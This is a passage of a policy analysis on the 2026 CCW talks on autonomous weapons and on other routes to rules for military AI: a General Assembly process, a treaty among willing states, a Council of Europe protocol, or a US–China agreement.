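| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

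Russia reportedly objected to the last two phrases to be removed. Delegates also heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The final version gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. The parties will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

### Was this progress?

The Swiss government called the mandate "a significant step forward" and argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots said that the diluted version would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and Løvold objected that the instrument has "no clear content and no settled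 legal status".

The Swiss have a point compared with 2023, because the experts will now draft an instrument instead of a list of possible elements. The word "elaborate" is also less of a defeat than it sounds, because the committee that the General Assembly set up in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, at Russia's own initiative, produced a treaty. More importantly, that committee knew it was writing a convention, while the CCW's experts do not know whether they are drafting law. Governments may concede less, or argue less carefully, over a text that might never bind them. Any party can also block the final decision in 2028, as Russia did in 2026.

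### What governments want

The United States prefers voluntary guidelines to new prohibitions, and open-ended "discussions" to negotiations. But it doesn't oppose every limit. In September it wanted stronger wording on the duration and area of attacks.

**Russia** maintains that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons. In an earlier working paper cited by JURIST, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, and do so by consensus. *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Oleg Postnikov, a senior arms control official in Russia's foreign ministry, refused to back an immediate ban in October 2026.

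**Israel** also considers existing law sufficient. **Türkiye**, a major exporter of armed drones, doesn't want the experts' work to become the basis of a binding agreement. **India** has argued that a treaty would be premature and that the CCW is the right place for the discussion, which helps explain why it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023.

**China** has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines these weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban would affect few weapons that any army would want, and China could support a treaty in principle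 with little effect on its own forces.

The seven-state group wants a binding protocol. It belongs to a majority that holds that the existing laws of war were written without automated targeting decisions in mind. Among other supporters, Norway called for "prohibitions and regulations", and Egypt wanted a fixed deadline.

**Ukraine's European partners** are divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland are among the seven, while Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland recently left the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. Accepting limits on autonomous weapons that Russia rejected would pose a similar risk for these five countries, though leaving the landmine ban doesn't show that they oppose such rules.

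### Law, definitions and secrecy

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons, so the argument that existing law is sufficient is partly right. But the law doesn't specify how long a drone may search for targets or what must happen when it loses contact, and armies that all claim to obey it can answer those questions differently. A government that believed existing law already required everything in a new protocol would lose little by signing it, though it might worry that writing a rule down would imply that the rule had not existed before, or would fix one side's interpretation. The compromise under discussion on Thursday partly addressed this concern, since the protocol would mostly have clarified or codified existing law, with new rules only "where necessary", but Russia and the United States did not accept that either.

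Definitions are a smaller obstacle than they once were. The experts' report contains a definition of an autonomous weapon that every party accepted, at least as a basis for further work. A treaty that also covered targeting or intelligence software would need a new definition, because governments have not agreed on what a decision-support system is. Each government would also have an incentive to favor a definition that excluded its own systems.

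Secrecy makes both problems worse. A government can't explain what it would lose from a limit on its targeting software without revealing something about how the software works, so it is easier to object to the word "negotiate". Secrecy also weakens public pressure, because people can't object to systems they don't know about. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The result probably overstates how strongly they feel, since they gave up nothing by agreeing.

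### Fear of cheating and the hope of winning

The United States and China declined to endorse the A Coruña document on military AI in February 2026. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", BTW Media reported. In this view, governments support responsible AI in theory but fear that adversaries will gain an advantage by ignoring the rules.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, are considering a ban on weapons that keep attacking after they lose contact with their operators. Each can obey the ban or secretly break it. The table ranks the four outcomes for each state, from first (best) to fourth (worst).

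| Outcome | Mutual fear: A | Mutual fear: B | A expects to win: A | A expects to win: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the ban | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Only B keeps it | 1st | 4th | 1st | 4th |
| Only A keeps it | 4th | 1st | 4th | 1st |
| Neither keeps it | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd |

In the case of mutual fear, both states would rather have a ban that both keep than no ban. But whatever B does, A does better by cheating. If B keeps the ban, A gets its first choice by cheating and its second by keeping the ban. If B cheats, A gets its third choice by cheating too and its fourth by keeping the ban. B has the same incentives, so both cheat and get their third choice instead of their second.

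Verification could solve this problem. If B would soon detect A's cheating and abandon the ban in response, A's advantage would not last. A would in effect be choosing between a ban that both states keep and no ban, and it prefers the ban.

In the other case, A has better software and more drones, and would rather compete than accept equal limits. Better inspections would not persuade it, because it would refuse the ban even if cheating were impossible. B would have to offer something in return, or narrow the ban to weapons that A doesn't much need. A might also change its mind if it began to lose its lead, or if its own weapons killed people it did not intend to kill.

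Brekelmans's description is rather generous to the governments that refused. A state in a true prisoner's dilemma has a good reason to negotiate, because it could obtain the inspections it needs through negotiations. In the November talks, the reported American and Russian arguments were about existing law, voluntary norms and procedure. Either government could also have vetoed the result, so agreeing to negotiate would have carried limited risk. Their refusal fits the second case better than the first. But the evidence is thin, because governments seldom explain their military calculations in public. The two governments may also have feared that negotiations would produce a text for others to adopt elsewhere.

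The rankings can also differ from one rule to another. Neither the United States nor China would gain much by letting software launch its nuclear weapons, so both may rank mutual restraint first. Neither would then be tempted to cheat as long as it trusted the other to comply. War can move mutual restraint down a country's ranking. In Ukraine, where jamming is common, a drone that can finish an attack without a radio link is far more valuable than it would be in peacetime. Reports have already linked autonomous weapons there to civilian deaths, according to Løvold.

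Distrust can also block talks before anyone discusses cheating. The dispute over the EU's speaking rights, which was unrelated to drones, took up part of the only week the parties had set aside to decide on the next mandate.

### How much does the consensus rule matter?

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision for any reason. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Other forums can settle at least their procedural disputes by vote.

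The consensus rule is meant to keep military powers in the negotiations. They would be less likely to take part if a majority made up of countries with few advanced weapons could write the rules for them. Abolishing the consensus rule would not solve the main problem. If the parties had voted in November, they would probably have started negotiations on a protocol, but Russia and the United States, whose weapons matter most, could still have declined to join it.

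Each of the remaining routes therefore involves a choice between a stronger text and the participation of the major military powers.

### The CCW's new mandate

The CCW has the best participation of any existing forum for rules on weapons, but it is also the least likely to produce a strong text, because governments that resisted the word "prohibitions" in 2026 will still have a veto when the experts report. The decision on legal form is likely to come in late 2028, around the time of the next US presidential election, which could change or delay the American position.

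If the parties to the CCW did agree on a binding protocol, it would take effect six months after the twentieth state accepted it, and it would bind only the states that accept it. The United States could therefore let a protocol go ahead without joining it, and might do so if it wanted to avoid blame for another failure.

The CCW deals with weapons used in armed conflict, so it could not cover intelligence agencies, except perhaps when they operate weapons. Targeting software would be easier to include, but the parties would have to extend a mandate they could barely agree on. The next two years of drafting could still be useful, because the experts will have to turn elements into clauses that other forums could use if the CCW fails again.

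### A process in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has 193 members and no veto. It can begin negotiations and approve a treaty by vote, and it has done so after consensus failed elsewhere. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The Assembly approved the same text a few days later by 154 votes to three. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia did not sign.

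That record gives more hope for reaching an agreement than for wide participation. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the Assembly's members negotiated in 2017, is a worse precedent because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on military AI would probably fall between the two. It would be more attractive to states than the nuclear ban if it regulated how armies use AI without requiring them to give it up.

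The 163 states that voted for the October resolution might not all support a new process. That resolution left the work with the CCW. An earlier one, backed by 161 states, did the same, and Stop Killer Robots said it confined formal work there "for the time being". A government content with slow talks can easily vote for such a resolution, but it would have to take a clearer position if the next one called a treaty conference.

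The General Assembly could include intelligence in the mandate, because its remit isn't limited to weapons. But its disarmament committee is not used to dealing with surveillance, and in 2018 governments from several blocs rejected talks on a surveillance treaty. A broader mandate would probably lose votes. Advocates might do better to seek a first treaty on military AI, including targeting software, and pursue intelligence separately.

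### A treaty among willing states

Supporters could also leave the UN framework and negotiate with any states that are willing. Canada did this with landmines in October 1996, after the CCW had produced only restrictions, and 122 states signed a complete ban 14 months later. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions. In November, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process", saying she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted legal limits in the CCW.

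A treaty among willing states could produce the strongest text. They could adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as well as the tests, review times and sealed records that the CCW's experts never included. They could also refuse to sell components to armies that ignored the rules. But the United States, Russia, China and Israel would almost certainly stay out, as they did with the landmine ban. Any stigma might also affect them less than the stigma against landmines did, because autonomous weapons may prove more useful in war.

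NATO members that joined a treaty would also have trouble working with allies that did not. Suppose a Dutch officer in an allied headquarters receives a list of targets from an American program whose reviewers have never been tested. A strict treaty would forbid the officer to act on the list, while a lenient one would let American practice replace the treaty's rules. The Convention on Cluster Munitions lets its members join military operations with states that still use the weapons, but bars members from using the weapons themselves. An AI treaty would need a more detailed clause, because allies in a headquarters share software in a way they do not share bombs.

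A treaty among willing states could cover intelligence, and some of those states already have independent overseers with good access. But the states depend on information from countries outside the treaty. New Zealand, one of the seven sponsors in the CCW, belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. If the treaty required New Zealand to show its overseers every risk score it received from an ally, the ally might stop sending them. A group that included several members of such an alliance would have more bargaining power than New Zealand alone.

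### A Council of Europe protocol

An additional protocol to the Council of Europe's AI convention would suit intelligence much better than weapons, because the organisation's statute excludes defence but not national security. Drafters could use the requirements European courts have already set for surveillance programmes and the rules on independent review in Convention 108+. The European Court of Human Rights also gives Europe a means of enforcement that the other forums lack.

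Agreement would also be somewhat easier to reach in the Council of Europe than in Geneva. Russia has not been a member since 2022, and the Committee of Ministers can adopt a treaty text by a two-thirds majority, so no single government can block one. A protocol would bind only the countries that ratified it.

Few states would join, however. Only the EU has ratified the parent convention, and its member states would have to join the protocol themselves for it to cover their intelligence services, accepting duties in the area that the convention exempts. The United States and Israel signed the convention when it did not affect their agencies, and they would have little reason to sign a protocol that covers them.

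A protocol limited to procedure might have a better chance. It could require independent access to AI systems, records of how analysts review flags, and tests of error rates, while leaving each country to decide whom it may watch. Even if only ten or fifteen European countries joined, it would affect many people, because their intelligence services exchange watchlists with one another and with other countries.

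### A US–China agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would include only two countries, but they have the most advanced AI. It would also avoid the quarrel between Russia and the EU. The two governments have already endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the dialogue they announced in September 2026 gives them somewhere to discuss further rules.

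A written agreement on nuclear launch seems the most realistic starting point, because each side would benefit from the other's restraint. It could also require independent confirmation of a machine's warning, and use the new channel for AI incidents to report malfunctions. Rules on drones would be much harder to agree on, because both armies are preparing for a possible war over Taiwan in which autonomous weapons could be decisive. One or both may therefore prefer competition to equal limits.

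A US president can make a political commitment, or sometimes a binding executive agreement, without the two-thirds Senate majority that a treaty needs. Either is quicker to reach than a treaty but easier for a successor to abandon. Other countries would have no part in writing a bilateral deal, but they could join it later. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests among themselves, and more than a hundred other states later joined.

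This is the least promising route for intelligence. The American and Chinese services are among each other's main targets, and neither government is likely to tell the other how its analysts use AI, let alone agree to a minimum time for reviewing a suspected spy's case.
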